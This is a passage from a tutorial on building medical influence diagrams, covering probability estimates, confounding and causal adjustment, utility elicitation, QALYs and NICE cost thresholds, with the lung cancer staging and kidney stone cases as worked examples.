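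(5p + q) / 6 = 0.1142, so p = 0.137 − 0.2q.

They also assumed that the share of carriers starts at p and rises steadily with time on the ventilator. The expert's 5% was consistent with these equations.

This result is weaker than it sounds, because the equations allow a wide range of values. If 5% of patients carry the bacterium after a day on the ventilator, p can be at most 5%, so q must be at least 44%. And q can't exceed 69%, or p would be negative. The estimate is therefore right only if patients with chronic lung disease are at least about nine times as likely as other patients to be carriers. The team could have asked the expert whether that is believable, and a specialist could probably have answered at once. Lucas and colleagues admit that the method needs many assumptions, and they value it mainly for making people look at their estimates more carefully.

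### Probabilities from published studies

Luque and colleagues didn't have enough patient data for MEDIASTINET, so they took the numbers from the literature. The numbers that matter for the simplified case all come from the 2013 staging guideline of the American College of Chest Physicians.

| Probability | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer in the N2 or N3 nodes, before any test | 30% | 19–42% |
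| Positive CT if the cancer is there (sensitivity) | 55% | 33–76% |
| Negative CT if it is not (specificity) | 81% | 41–99.5% |
| Positive biopsy if the cancer is there, after a positive CT | 78% | 41–98.5% |
| Negative biopsy if it is not, after a positive CT | 99.5% | 94–100% |

Every patient in the simplified case has a positive CT, so the diagram first needs the probability of cancer given that result. Out of 1,000 patients scanned, 300 have the cancer, and 165 of them have a positive scan (300 × 0.55). Of the 700 without the cancer, 133 have a positive scan (700 × 0.19). The probability is therefore 165 / 298, or 55.4%. The diagram also needs the probability of a positive biopsy, which is 78% with the cancer and 0.5% without it.

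The intervals come from second-order distributions, which the sensitivity analysis will need later. If a study reports m cases of interest among n patients, the distribution is Beta(m, n − m). The text of the MEDIASTINET paper prints the second parameter as n, but this must be a slip. The paper's one estimate of this type is the biopsy's specificity after a negative CT, 97.1% with an interval of 89.7–99.9%. Beta(34, 1), for 34 correct results in 35 patients, gives these figures, while Beta(34, 35) would have a mean of 49%.

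Beta(m, n − m) effectively uses no prior, so it is undefined when all the patients have the same result. With 35 correct results out of 35, the second parameter would be zero, but both parameters must be positive. Adding one imaginary correct result and one imaginary incorrect result avoids this, but it pulls estimates from small samples noticeably towards 50%. For 34 correct results out of 35, the mean falls from 97.1% to 94.6%, which nearly doubles the estimated false positive rate.

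If a source gives a mean μ and a standard deviation σ instead of counts, the formulas are

z = μ(1 − μ) / σ² − 1, α = zμ, β = z(1 − μ).

Here z is the equivalent sample size. In the paper, the first formula multiplies by σ², but it has to divide by σ². If the source gives a mean and a 95% interval, a computer can search for the Beta distribution that fits both.

Sources often give only a mean. In that case, Luque and colleagues set the standard deviation to one fifth of the mean, a convention from a British assessment of cochlear implants. For the 30% prevalence, σ is 0.06, so z = 0.21 / 0.0036 − 1 = 57.3, and the distribution is Beta(17.2, 40.1). For the biopsy's sensitivity of 78%, σ is 0.156 and z is 6.05, which gives Beta(4.7, 1.3).

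The convention has odd consequences. It gives the 78% as much uncertainty as an estimate from six patients, and the biopsy's 4% sensitivity after a negative CT as much as an estimate from 599. Writing the 78% as a miss rate of 22%, which is the same fact, would have made it equivalent to an estimate from 88 patients. For a specificity of 99.5%, the convention gives a standard deviation larger than any Beta distribution with that mean can have, so the team had to divide that standard deviation by ten.

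This matters when new data arrive. Suppose a hospital finds that its biopsies detected 12 of 20 cancers. With the Beta(4.7, 1.3) prior, the new estimate of sensitivity is (4.7 + 12) / (6 + 20), or 64%. With the prior based on the miss rate, it is 75%. It is better to look up how many patients the original study had, or to ask an expert how many cases the estimate should count as.

Published numbers also come from other patients, who may differ from a hospital's own. At the bottom of the interval, where 19% of a hospital's patients have the cancer, the probability of cancer after a positive CT would be 40%. At the top, it would be 68%. A hospital that knows its own prevalence should use that figure.

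### Why tables below a decision are different

The table for a variable that a decision affects needs probabilities under intervention, and the frequencies in past cases can be badly misleading.

Charig, Webb and colleagues (1986), in *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi*, compared treatments for kidney stones, counting a treatment as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm after three months. Open surgery succeeded in 273 of 350 patients (78%), and a keyhole operation called percutaneous nephrolithotomy succeeded in 289 of 350 (83%). Nickerson and Brown (2019), in *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither*, separate the patients by stone size in a table based on the original paper, and the keyhole method no longer looks better.

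| | Open surgery | Keyhole method |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than keyhole surgery for both small and large stones. It did worse overall because three quarters of its patients had large stones, which are harder to treat, while more than three quarters of the keyhole patients had small ones. Stone size is a confounder, meaning it affected both which operation patients had and how well the operation worked.

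To remove its influence, work out what would have happened if all 700 patients had received the same operation. Small stones account for 357 of them (51%) and large ones for 343 (49%), so the success rates are:

- open surgery: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83.3%
- keyhole method: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 77.9%

The order has reversed. If success were all that mattered, a diagram with the raw percentages would recommend the wrong operation.

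This calculation is an example of the back-door adjustment formula, which comes from Pearl's work on causation. For an option t, an outcome y and a confounder z,

P(y | do(t)) = Σ P(y | t, z) × P(z),

where the sum runs over the values of z, and do(t) means that somebody imposes the option. *Causal Confirmation Measures* explains the difference from the raw percentage as a change of weights. The raw figure weights each stone size by how common it was among patients who had that operation, and the adjusted one by how common it was among all patients.

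The formula gives the right answer under three conditions. First, the option must not affect z. Adjusting for bleeding during the operation, for example, would hide any benefit that comes from an operation causing less bleeding. Second, the variables in z must block every "back-door path", which is a path in the graph between the option and the outcome that starts with an arrow into the option. In the kidney case, one such path runs from the operation back to stone size and on to success. Third, some patients with each value of z must have received each option, because otherwise the data contain no outcomes to average for that combination.

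A diagram may not need the formula. If the surgeon knows the size of the stone before choosing, the builder should include stone size as a chance node with arrows into both the choice and the outcome. The four percentages for small and large stones then go into the outcome's table. The adjusted figures are for a diagram that leaves stone size out, or for a surgeon who must choose without knowing it.

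These numbers are not a sound basis for choosing an operation today. The adjusted difference of 5.4 points is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly −1 to 12, partly because only 80 keyhole patients had large stones. Open surgery also cost the health service almost twice as much (£3,500 against £1,861). Chen, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Percutaneous nephrolithotomy versus open surgery*, pooled later studies of staghorn stones, which are large and branched. They found no significant difference in how many patients were eventually free of stones, but fewer complications with the keyhole method.

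The lung case has the same problem in two places. First, the biopsy result depends on a decision, and the 78% sensitivity comes from patients whose doctors chose to do the biopsy. If those doctors preferred patients whose lymph nodes were easy to reach, the sensitivity would fall once every patient with a positive scan had a biopsy. Second, the utility table contains life expectancies under each treatment, and for patients without cancer in the middle nodes, the figures for surgery and chemoradiotherapy come from different publications. If surgeons operated mainly on fitter patients, part of the apparent benefit of surgery is due to the patients' fitness.

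### Confounders nobody recorded

The second condition, that z blocks every back-door path, is the hardest to satisfy because you can't tell from the data whether something is missing. Charig's patients weren't randomly assigned, so the surgeons may have considered things besides the size of the stone, such as age or general health.

It is possible to work out how strong a missing confounder would have to be. Nickerson and Brown use a result by the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. If a treatment has no effect and a two-state confounder is responsible for the whole difference between the groups, then

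difference in success = (effect of the confounder on success) × (difference in how common it is).

Stone size passes this test easily. Treatment succeeded in 88% of patients with small stones and 72% of those with large ones, a gap of 16 points, and the share of patients with small stones was 52 points higher in the keyhole group. If the two operations were equally good, this difference in stone size would have made the keyhole group's success rate about 8 points higher. It was only 4.6 points higher, which again suggests that open surgery was the more successful operation.

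The same formula shows roughly what could explain away the adjusted advantage of open surgery. If good general health raised the chance of success by 20 points, the share of healthy patients would have to be 27 points higher in the open-surgery group, since 0.20 × 0.27 = 0.054. A surgeon who worked there could say whether such a difference was likely. If it was, the builder should widen the second-order distributions for these numbers, because the usual intervals only reflect uncertainty from the limited number of patients.

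### Randomised trials and other populations

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so no confounder affects the choice and there are no back-door paths to block. If patients follow their assigned treatment and few drop out, the raw percentages can be used as the probabilities under intervention.

But trials are often small and accept only certain patients. Rocchi and colleagues note that a drug may work through the same mechanism everywhere and still be more effective in some groups than in others. When the groups differ in something the trial recorded, the builder can take the trial's results for each kind of patient and weight them by how common that kind is in the new population. If the four kidney-stone percentages had come from a trial, then at a clinic where 80% of patients have large stones, open surgery would succeed in 0.2 × 93.1% + 0.8 × 73.0% = 77% of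 cases and the keyhole method in 72%. *Augmenting Limited and Biased RCTs through Pseudo-Sample Matching-Based Observational Data Fusion Method* (2025) describes weighting the individual patients in the trial instead, which has the same effect.

What else a researcher can do depends on what the new population's records contain. *Targeted Learning for Externally Controlled Trials and Beyond* (2026) distinguishes records that have only patients' characteristics, records that also have the outcomes of untreated patients, and records that also have the outcomes of both treated and untreated patients. The weighting above requires only the characteristics from these records.

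If the records include outcomes under both options, researchers can use the large but biased set of records to learn how the effect varies between patients, then use the small trial to remove the bias. Suppose a drug appears to raise survival by 10 percentage points in patients under 70 and by 8 points in older ones, based on the records, but the gain is only 4 points in a trial limited to patients under 70. The records overstate the effect by 6 points in the younger group, so the corrected estimate for the older group is 2 points. This estimate assumes that the bias is the same at both ages, which researchers can't check with the trial because it had no older patients.

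Populations may also differ in ways that nobody measured. *Sharp Bounds for Treatment Effect Generalization under Outcome Distribution Shift* (2026) deals with this by calculating a range for the effect in the new population. An influence diagram can use a range. If the same option is best at every value in the range, the uncertainty doesn't matter to the decision.

When there is no trial, researchers can describe the trial they would like to run, including who could join, what the options are and when follow-up starts, and then imitate it as closely as possible with existing records. *Using the target trial framework for combining information* (2026) extends this approach to combining trials with other data. Writing down the imaginary trial helps people notice mistakes, such as leaving out patients who died before their treatment could begin, but it doesn't correct for unrecorded confounders.

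### Records made under an old policy

Caruana and colleagues studied pneumonia records from a mid-1990s project. The project aimed to predict which patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced rules that people could read, and it learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

The pattern in the records was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died at a lower rate than the general population. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably also fared better because they pay more attention to their breathing and seek help sooner. A hospital that followed the model's predictions might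 have sent these patients home.

For example, suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die if they get intensive care and 30% die if they don't, and that 95% of them get it. The records will show a death rate of 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30%, or about 6%, which is well below the 11% for all patients in the real data. The 6% is a good prediction of the death rate if the hospital changes nothing, but deciding whether to admit these patients requires the 30% death rate without intensive care.

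The adjustment formula can recover the 30% if the records show who got intensive care, and if the few patients who didn't were otherwise similar to those who did. If every patient with asthma got intensive care, the third condition fails, and more data from that hospital can't show what would happen without it. The number then has to come from an expert or from a hospital with a different policy.

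The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers chose a simpler, less accurate model to use on patients. They could have fixed the asthma problem, but they worried about similar problems hidden in the networks, which nobody could read. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate model that people could still read, and it learned the same pattern about asthma. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and Caruana and colleagues suspect the same explanation. An expert can make the model safer by deleting such a pattern or reversing it by hand, but the new number is then the expert's opinion, not an estimate from data.

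An influence diagram makes this mistake easier to avoid because the builder has to include the care decision and fill in a separate row for each option. The builder would easily notice that the data contain few or no cases for the row on patients with asthma treated at home.

### Accurate predictions that make decisions worse

Checking a model's accuracy after people start using it may not reveal that it leads to bad decisions. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that offers radiotherapy to patients with terminal cancer. To avoid treating people for whom the benefit wouldn't justify the side effects, the hospital decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. The model correctly predicts shorter survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, so they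 no longer get radiotherapy. But fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy better than slow-growing ones, so the hospital is now treating the wrong patients.

Suppose that half the patients have each type of tumour, and that their chances of surviving for six months are as follows.

| | With radiotherapy | Without radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing tumour | 70% | 70% |
| Fast-growing tumour | 40% | 20% |

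The share of patients who survived fell from 55% when everyone got radiotherapy to 45% under the new policy. Yet the model seems to have improved, because its AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.75. The AUC, a common measure of accuracy, is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. It rose because the patients the model predicted would die early are now even more likely to do so.

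The opposite can happen too. If doctors give extra treatment to patients with a high predicted risk and the treatment works, fewer of them die, and the model's predictions look less accurate. A hospital that judged the model by its accuracy might then stop using it, even though using it was saving lives.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove a result about calibration. A model is calibrated if, among patients to whom it gives a 40% chance, 40% really have the outcome. They show that if a model is calibrated both before and after doctors start using it to choose treatments, then for every kind of patient either the treatment stayed the same or the change in treatment made no difference. A model that stays perfectly calibrated has therefore not helped anyone. In the radiotherapy example, the model gives patients with fast-growing tumours a 40% chance of survival, and only 20% now survive,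 so checking calibration would at least have shown that something had changed.

The proofs cover a simple case with one characteristic that has two possible values, one treatment, and a past policy of treating either everybody or nobody. Real policies are more complicated, and it is unclear how often such harm occurs in practice. In simulations, though, some harmful models became more accurate even when the treatment worked about equally well for both groups, so the problem doesn't depend on an unusual kind of treatment.

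They recommend testing a model with a cluster randomised trial, which randomly assigns doctors to have access to the model or not and compares how the two groups' patients fare. They also recommend that the model predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment. An influence diagram needs the same kind of predictions in the tables for variables downstream of its decisions.

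## Assigning utilities to the outcomes

The utility table is the last one to fill in. In the lung case it has eight entries, one for each combination of biopsy or no biopsy, surgery or chemoradiotherapy, and cancer or no cancer in the middle lymph nodes. Data can show how long patients live after each treatment, but how a year in pain compares with a year in good health, and how much a year of life is worth in money, have to come from somebody's preferences.

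### What the numbers on the scale mean

The utility scale comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Like a temperature scale, it has an arbitrary zero and an arbitrary unit. You can assign 0 to the worse of any two outcomes and 1 to the better, and your preferences then determine the utility of every other outcome.

If u is a utility function, then so is a × u + b for any positive a and any b. Each strategy's expected utility changes from EU to a × EU + b, so the strategies stay in the same order. It makes no sense to say that an outcome at 0.8 is twice as good as one at 0.4, just as 20 °C isn't twice as hot as 10 °C. But you can compare differences. If the worst outcome has utility 0, the best has 1 and a third outcome has 0.8, then going from the worst to the third gains four times as much as going from the third to the best.

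The builder can ignore anything that every option shares. In the simplified lung case, every patient has already had a €199 CT scan, so including that cost would lower all eight utilities by the same amount and wouldn't change which option is best. Numbers from two different scales don't belong in one table until the builder has converted them to the same endpoints.

### Asking people about health

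The standard gamble follows directly from the definition of the scale. The analyst asks someone to compare living 10 more years with a certain condition, then dying, with taking a treatment that gives 10 years in full health if it works and kills immediately if it doesn't. The analyst then asks what chance of success would make the two options equally good to that person. If the answer is 70%, and 10 years in full health has a utility of 1 and immediate death a utility of 0, the utility of the condition is 0.70 × 1 + 0.30 × 0 = 0.70.

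In the time trade-off, a person says how many years in full health would be just as good as 10 years with the condition, with no risk involved. If the answer is 7, the utility is 7 / 10 = 0.7. Some people would rather die at once than live in a very bad state, and for them its utility is below zero.

Either answer can serve as the quality weight in a quality-adjusted life year (QALY). Ten years at a weight of 0.7 make 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health.

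The health condition can affect which question is easier to answer. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* used the gamble for people with brain tumours because their seizures are short and come and go, and its researchers thought that people would find a risk easier to consider than giving up days of life.

Few builders interview people about every state in their model. Many take the utilities from the EQ-5D, a questionnaire that asks patients about walking, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. In its newer version each item has five levels, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sets of answers. A value set is a table that gives a utility for each one. *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan, 2026) used 1,200 time trade-off interviews with members of the public. The interviews covered only 102 of the states, and a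 statistical model estimated the utilities of the rest.

### Why the methods disagree

The two questions should give the same number but often don't. *QALYs without bias?* reports an experiment in which 97 students in Rotterdam valued the same states both ways, imagining that they fell ill at 50 with 20 years left to live. The researchers also measured how each student treated probabilities, losses and lengths of life, and used those measurements to correct the answers.

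| Health state | Standard gamble | Time trade-off | Gamble, corrected | Trade-off, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight problems with walking and usual activities | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Moderate problems with walking, slight problems with usual activities, slight pain | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Moderate problems with walking and usual activities, slight problems with self-care, severe pain | 0.52 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.28 |

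One cause of the gap is probability weighting, the tendency to treat large probabilities as smaller than they are and small ones as larger. Bleichrodt (2002), in *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities*, gives the example of someone who states 70% in the gamble but weighs it as if it were 55%. The gamble then gives a utility of 0.70, when the true utility is about 0.55. The time trade-off avoids this bias because it involves no probabilities.

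Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains, raises both numbers. People who imagine having the condition see death, or a shorter life, as a loss, and they demand a lot before they will accept it. If losses count L times as much as gains, and the person otherwise takes probabilities and years at face value, then a stated utility s stands for a true utility of

s / (s + L × (1 − s)).

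The median student had an L of 2. Correcting for this lowers a stated 0.75 to 0.60 and a stated 0.67 to 0.50, so loss aversion inflates the values from both methods by similar amounts and can't explain the gap between them.

The time trade-off has its own bias because it assumes that every year of life is worth the same, while most people value near years more than distant ones. If someone considers 7 healthy years as good as 10 years with a condition, the 3 years they give up are probably worth less than 30% of the total to them, so their answer makes the condition look worse than they find it. Bleichrodt describes a bias in the other direction, in which people who have to answer in years pay extra attention to years and so give up fewer of them.

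After all the corrections, the students' two sets of numbers agreed closely, which supports this explanation. The corrected numbers are harder to believe, since a weight of 0.5 makes a year with slight walking problems worth only half a healthy year. Fitting standard curves to the students' answers instead left a gap of about 0.1 between the two sets. Of the 97 students, 29 gave some state a lower value than one that was plainly worse.

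The gap also varies from study to study. Balázs and Brodszky (2026), in *Do we agree on health state outcomes?*, pooled twelve studies, most of them of patients valuing their own health. The time trade-off averaged only 0.01 below the standard gamble and a simple rating scale. Its average difference from questionnaires such as the EQ-5D was also close to zero, but single studies could differ by 0.1 to 0.2 in either direction. Nine of the twelve studies had concluded that agreement was poor or absent.

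Bleichrodt warns against correcting one bias at a time. The biases in the time trade-off pull in opposite directions, and tentative evidence suggests they roughly cancel, so removing only one could make the result worse. The biases in the standard gamble mostly push utilities upwards. This is a reasonable case for using the time trade-off first, then asking some of the same people the standard gamble question to see how much their answers differ.

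### Money and attitudes to risk

The usual way to assign utilities to amounts of money is to ask for certainty equivalents. A certainty equivalent is the sure amount that someone finds exactly as good as a gamble. Suppose a company has an even chance of winning $100 million or nothing. The average is $50 million, but the directors are risk averse and would sell the chance for as little as $38 million, which is their certainty equivalent. If nothing has a utility of 0 and $100 million has a utility of 1, then $38 million has a utility of 0.5. Their certainty equivalent for an even chance of $38 million or nothing has a utility of 0.25, and more questions of this kind give enough points to draw a curve.

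Analysts often replace the curve with the exponential utility function,

u(v) = 1 − e^(−v/R),

where R is the risk tolerance. A larger R means less aversion to risk. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is −R × ln(E[e^(−v/R)]), where E stands for the average over the possible results. The directors' answer of $38 million corresponds to a risk tolerance of $100 million. With a tolerance of $500 million, which Bhattacharjya and Shachter (2012), in *Three new sensitivity analysis methods for influence diagrams*, give to the owner of an oil field, the same chance would be worth $47.5 million.

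One question is enough to find R. What is the largest amount X for which you would toss a coin to win X or lose half of X? R is about 1.04 times the answer.

With an exponential utility function, if every result of a gamble improves by $10 million, its certainty equivalent also rises by $10 million. The value of any change to the situation is therefore the certainty equivalent with the change minus the one without it. Bhattacharjya and Shachter note that no other risk-averse function allows this. A bet that wins or loses $50 on a coin toss is worth −$2.50 to a person with a risk tolerance of $500, and so is a second bet on the same toss with the payoffs reversed. But someone who already holds the first bet should pay up to $2.50 for the second, because the two cancel out.

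The function gives odd results over very large ranges. With a risk tolerance R of $500 million, an even chance of winning a prize is never worth more than about $347 million, however large the prize. For sums that are small compared with R, the curve is nearly straight, so the builder can use the money itself as the utility.

In MEDIASTINET, Luque and colleagues make utility linear in both euros and QALYs. That suits a ministry, which pays for so many patients that good and bad results average out. A single patient gets only one result, and may prefer a safer treatment with a shorter life expectancy. Bleichrodt cites a 1978 paper on lung cancer as part of the evidence that people value each extra year of life less than the one before.

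### Outcomes with several objectives

Sometimes outcomes differ in many ways at once. For the newborn jaundice diagram, doctors and parents identified six attributes for judging an outcome: economic cost, social cost, emotional cost, the risk of hospital admission, injuries from the treatment and injuries from the jaundice. Experts would have to give 5,400 values to specify the utility function directly. Bielza and colleagues point out that comparing the outcomes in pairs would take 14,577,300 comparisons.

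The remedy is to give each attribute its own utility function, from 0 for its worst level to 1 for its best, and to combine these with a formula. The simplest formula is additive:

u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + … + k₆u₆,

where the scaling constants k₁ to k₆ add up to 1. It is valid only under additive independence, which means that a person cares how likely each level of each attribute is, but not which levels occur together. To test this with two attributes, ask parents to choose between two coin tosses:

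- Heads, the baby is unharmed and stays with the mother. Tails, the baby is injured and separated from her.
- Heads, the baby is unharmed but separated from her. Tails, the baby is injured but stays with her.

Both tosses give a 50% chance of injury and a 50% chance of separation, so someone with additive utilities has no preference between them. Many parents would probably prefer the second toss, which rules out the worst combination, and the additive formula is wrong for those parents.

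The multiplicative formula allows for such preferences:

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₁u₁) × (1 + Kk₂u₂) × … × (1 + Kk₆u₆).

A multiplicative utility function requires mutual utility independence, which means that a person's attitude to gambles on some of the attributes doesn't depend on the fixed levels of the others. The analyst can test this by asking for a certainty equivalent twice. For example, the analyst asks the parents what fixed number of days would be just as bad as an even chance of their baby spending 0 or 10 days away from the mother. If they say 6, the analyst asks again, this time supposing that the baby has an injury. The answer should still be 6. Strictly, the condition covers every group of attributes, so the analyst should also check that the way people trade one attribute against another doesn't change with the levels of the rest.

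A scaling constant is the utility of an outcome that is best on one attribute and worst on all the others, so you can find it with a gamble question. Suppose the parents think that "unharmed but separated" is as good as a 90% chance of the best outcome and a 10% chance of the worst, and that "injured but together" is as good as a 30% chance of the best outcome and a 70% chance of the worst. The constants are then 0.9 and 0.3, which add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the additive formula again doesn't apply. With two attributes, K is (1 − 0.9 − 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3), or −0.74. The first coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second 0.6, which is consistent with a preference for the second.

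Trade-offs can replace some of the gambles. If ending the separation is worth exactly as much as reducing a severe injury to a moderate one, and that reduction covers a third of the injury scale, then the constant for separation is a third of the constant for injury, 0.9, or 0.3.

An attribute's scaling constant depends on the range of values the attribute can take, so it doesn't measure how important the attribute is in general. If the longest possible separation were an hour, the constant for separation would be close to zero, even for parents who care a great deal about it. Asking people to rate each attribute's importance out of ten is therefore a poor way to set the constants.

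With these formulas, the experts have to answer far fewer questions. If the six attributes had, say, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 6 levels, there would be 5,400 combinations, but the experts would only have to give 14 intermediate utilities and six constants.

When the independence conditions fail, graphs can show which attributes interact, much as they do for probabilities. In a generalised additive model, the utility is a sum of functions over groups of attributes that may overlap, such as f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₃(a, b, c) + f₄(c, d). The value of a level of c can then depend on a, b and d. CP-nets record only which level of each attribute people prefer when everything else is equal. These preferences are easier to ask about than numerical utilities, but calculating expected utility requires numbers, which UCP-nets add. Utility diagrams suit cases in which the worst level of one attribute, such as death,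 makes the whole outcome the worst possible. Bielza and colleagues caution that all these models reduce the number of questions without making people's answers more consistent.

### The utilities in the lung case

When cancer has reached the middle nodes, 96% of patients survive surgery, and those who do get 1.17 QALYs. Death counts as 0 QALYs, so the expected value of surgery for these patients is 0.96 × 1.17 + 0.04 × 0 = 1.123 QALYs.

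The next step is to subtract the cost, after converting it into QALYs:

net health benefit = QALYs − cost / λ.

Here λ is the willingness to pay, the most the decision maker would spend to gain one QALY. Luque and colleagues use €30,000, an estimate for the Spanish public health system. At that rate, the €9,764 cost of surgery is equivalent to 0.325 QALYs, and the €4,143 cost of chemoradiotherapy to 0.138 QALYs.

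The biopsy also costs €80, equivalent to 0.0027 QALYs, or about one day in full health. It occasionally does harm, which averages 0.0001 QALYs per biopsy, or roughly an hour. Doing the biopsy therefore lowers every utility by 0.0028 QALYs.

| Treatment | Cancer in middle nodes | QALYs | Cost in QALYs | Utility without biopsy | Utility with biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgery | Yes | 1.17 × 0.96 = 1.123 | 0.325 | 0.798 | 0.795 |
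| Surgery | No | 5.75 × 0.978 = 5.624 | 0.325 | 5.298 | 5.295 |
| Chemoradiotherapy | Yes | 1.25 × 0.98 = 1.225 | 0.138 | 1.087 | 1.084 |
| Chemoradiotherapy | No | 2.64 × 0.98 = 2.587 | 0.138 | 2.449 | 2.446 |

Of the two possible mistakes, operating on a patient whose cancer has spread loses 0.29, about two thirds of which is the extra cost of surgery. Withholding surgery from a patient whose cancer hasn't spread loses 2.85, nearly ten times as much.

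Subtracting the cost makes the utility additive, which requires additive independence between money and health. This is plausible for the ministry, because a few thousand euros matter equally little to its budget whether the patient lives one year or five. The assumption would probably fail for a family that had to sell its house to pay for the operation.

The builder can check the table by comparing an outcome with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. Without the biopsy, the worst outcome has a value of 0.798 and the best 5.298. Chemoradiotherapy for a patient without spread has a value of 2.449, which is 37% of the way from worst to best, so the model treats it as equal to a 37% chance of the best outcome and a 63% chance of the worst. A patient who would clearly prefer the chemoradiotherapy to that gamble is more averse to risk than the model assumes.

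### Whose preferences count

A diagram for one patient should use that patient's preferences. A public body has to choose between the preferences of patients, who know what the condition is like, and those of the general public, who pay for the treatment and might one day need it. *Health State Valuations of Patients and the General Public Analytically Compared* pooled 30 studies and found a small difference with the time trade-off, where patients gave values about 0.05 higher than other people did, and no real difference with the standard gamble. Perhaps patients adapt to their condition in ways that healthy people don't foresee.

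Utilities also depend on whether people answer for themselves or for someone else. Hoogenboom and Lipman (2025), in *Loss aversion in EQ-5D-Y-3L*, note that adults would give up fewer years of life to avoid a health condition when they answer for a 10-year-old child than for themselves, which makes the same condition look milder in a child.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether new treatments are good value for the health service in England, uses the public's values. On 27 August 2026 it confirmed that it would adopt the new British value set. Lamb (2026), writing for the drug industry's trade association in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, says that under the new values, treatments that extend life tend to look better value and treatments that only improve its quality tend to look worse. Both effects appear whenever the value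 of living with an illness goes up. If a condition's value rises from 0.5 to 0.6, an extra year with it gains 0.6 instead of 0.5, but a cure gains only 0.4 a year instead of 0.5. A value set based on the answers of 1,200 people can therefore shift money from one group of patients to another.

### Objections to QALYs

The most serious objection is about fairness to people with lasting disabilities. If someone's condition has a weight of 0.6, giving them ten more years of life gains 6 QALYs, while giving a healthy person ten more years gains 10, so a rule that maximises QALYs would favour the healthy person. One reply is that many medical decisions, including the choice between surgery and chemoradiotherapy, involve options for the same patient, so they don't favour one patient over another. But the objection still applies when a ministry uses one price per QALY to divide money between diseases,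 unless it adds a rule to protect disabled patients.

Critics also object that a QALY counts the same whoever receives it, although many people would give priority to the very ill. A health service can respond by paying more for some QALYs than for others. NICE allows higher prices for treatments of the most severe diseases and accepts £100,000 to £300,000 per QALY for treatments of ultra-rare diseases. Such adjustments can have opposing effects. OHE's *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set* points out that NICE's severity rule had given treatments at the end of life a relatively low priority, while the new value set may make life-extending cancer treatments for the same patients look like better value.

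A more technical objection is that multiplying quality by time assumes a condition's weight doesn't depend on how long it lasts. A month on a ventilator may be bearable even if ten years would not be. Bleichrodt reports that experiments support treating quality and duration separately, but not the assumption that every year counts equally. A builder who doubts the assumption can avoid QALYs in a small problem. The lung case has only four combinations of treatment and cancer, so a patient could value each as a whole with a standard gamble.

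### The price of a QALY

In England, NICE used to accept treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY, and the range recently rose to £25,000 to £35,000. A drug that costs £8,000 more than the current treatment and adds 0.25 QALYs costs £32,000 per QALY, which is above the old range but within the new one. NICE had not formally raised its thresholds since it began in 1999, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States*. The new range applies only to NICE's technology appraisals, which cover medicines and some other health technologies. NICE expects to accept three to five more medicines a year as a result.

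NICE argues that in a health service funded by taxes, the government should decide how much to spend. The UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* reports that 40% of written responses to a consultation on giving ministers the power to set the threshold raised concerns about political interference. The drug industry's trade association is pleased with the results so far. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the association's estimate, which counts the patients who gain access to new drugs. A full account would also count what the health service gives up to pay for them. If it could buy a QALY elsewhere for £15,000, then paying £35,000 for one would leave patients as a whole worse off.

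A builder can't settle this question but can make the number easy to see and change. In MEDIASTINET, the willingness to pay, λ, has its own node, so another country's ministry can enter its own figure. Setting 1/λ to zero makes the model ignore costs.

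## Solving the diagram and finding its mistakes

The diagram now has all its numbers, so the builder can solve it, which means filling in each decision's empty table. Software normally does this, but working through a small case by hand shows where a recommendation comes from and gives the builder figures to check the software against.

### Working backwards

You start with the last decision, because the value of an earlier choice depends on what the decision maker will do after it. For each set of facts the decision maker might know at that point, you average each option's utility over whatever is still unknown and record the option with the highest average. The last decision is now a fixed rule, so you can treat it as a chance node and move on to the decision before it, as Jensen and Nielsen explain in *Probabilistic decision graphs for optimization under uncertainty* (2013).

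Luque and Díez, in *Decision analysis with influence diagrams using Elvira's explanation facilities*, write this as a single formula. For the lung case, let b be the choice about the biopsy, r its result, t the treatment and c whether the cancer has reached the middle lymph nodes. The highest expected utility is

max over b of Σᵣ [ max over t of Σ꜀ P(c) × P(r | b, c) × u(b, t, c) ].

The formula works from the inside out, starting with the sum over c because the doctor never learns c and has to average over it. The doctor sees r before choosing the treatment, so the formula finds the best treatment separately for each result. If the sum over c stood outside the choice of treatment, the formula would describe a doctor who already knew whether the cancer had spread.

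### The lung case by hand

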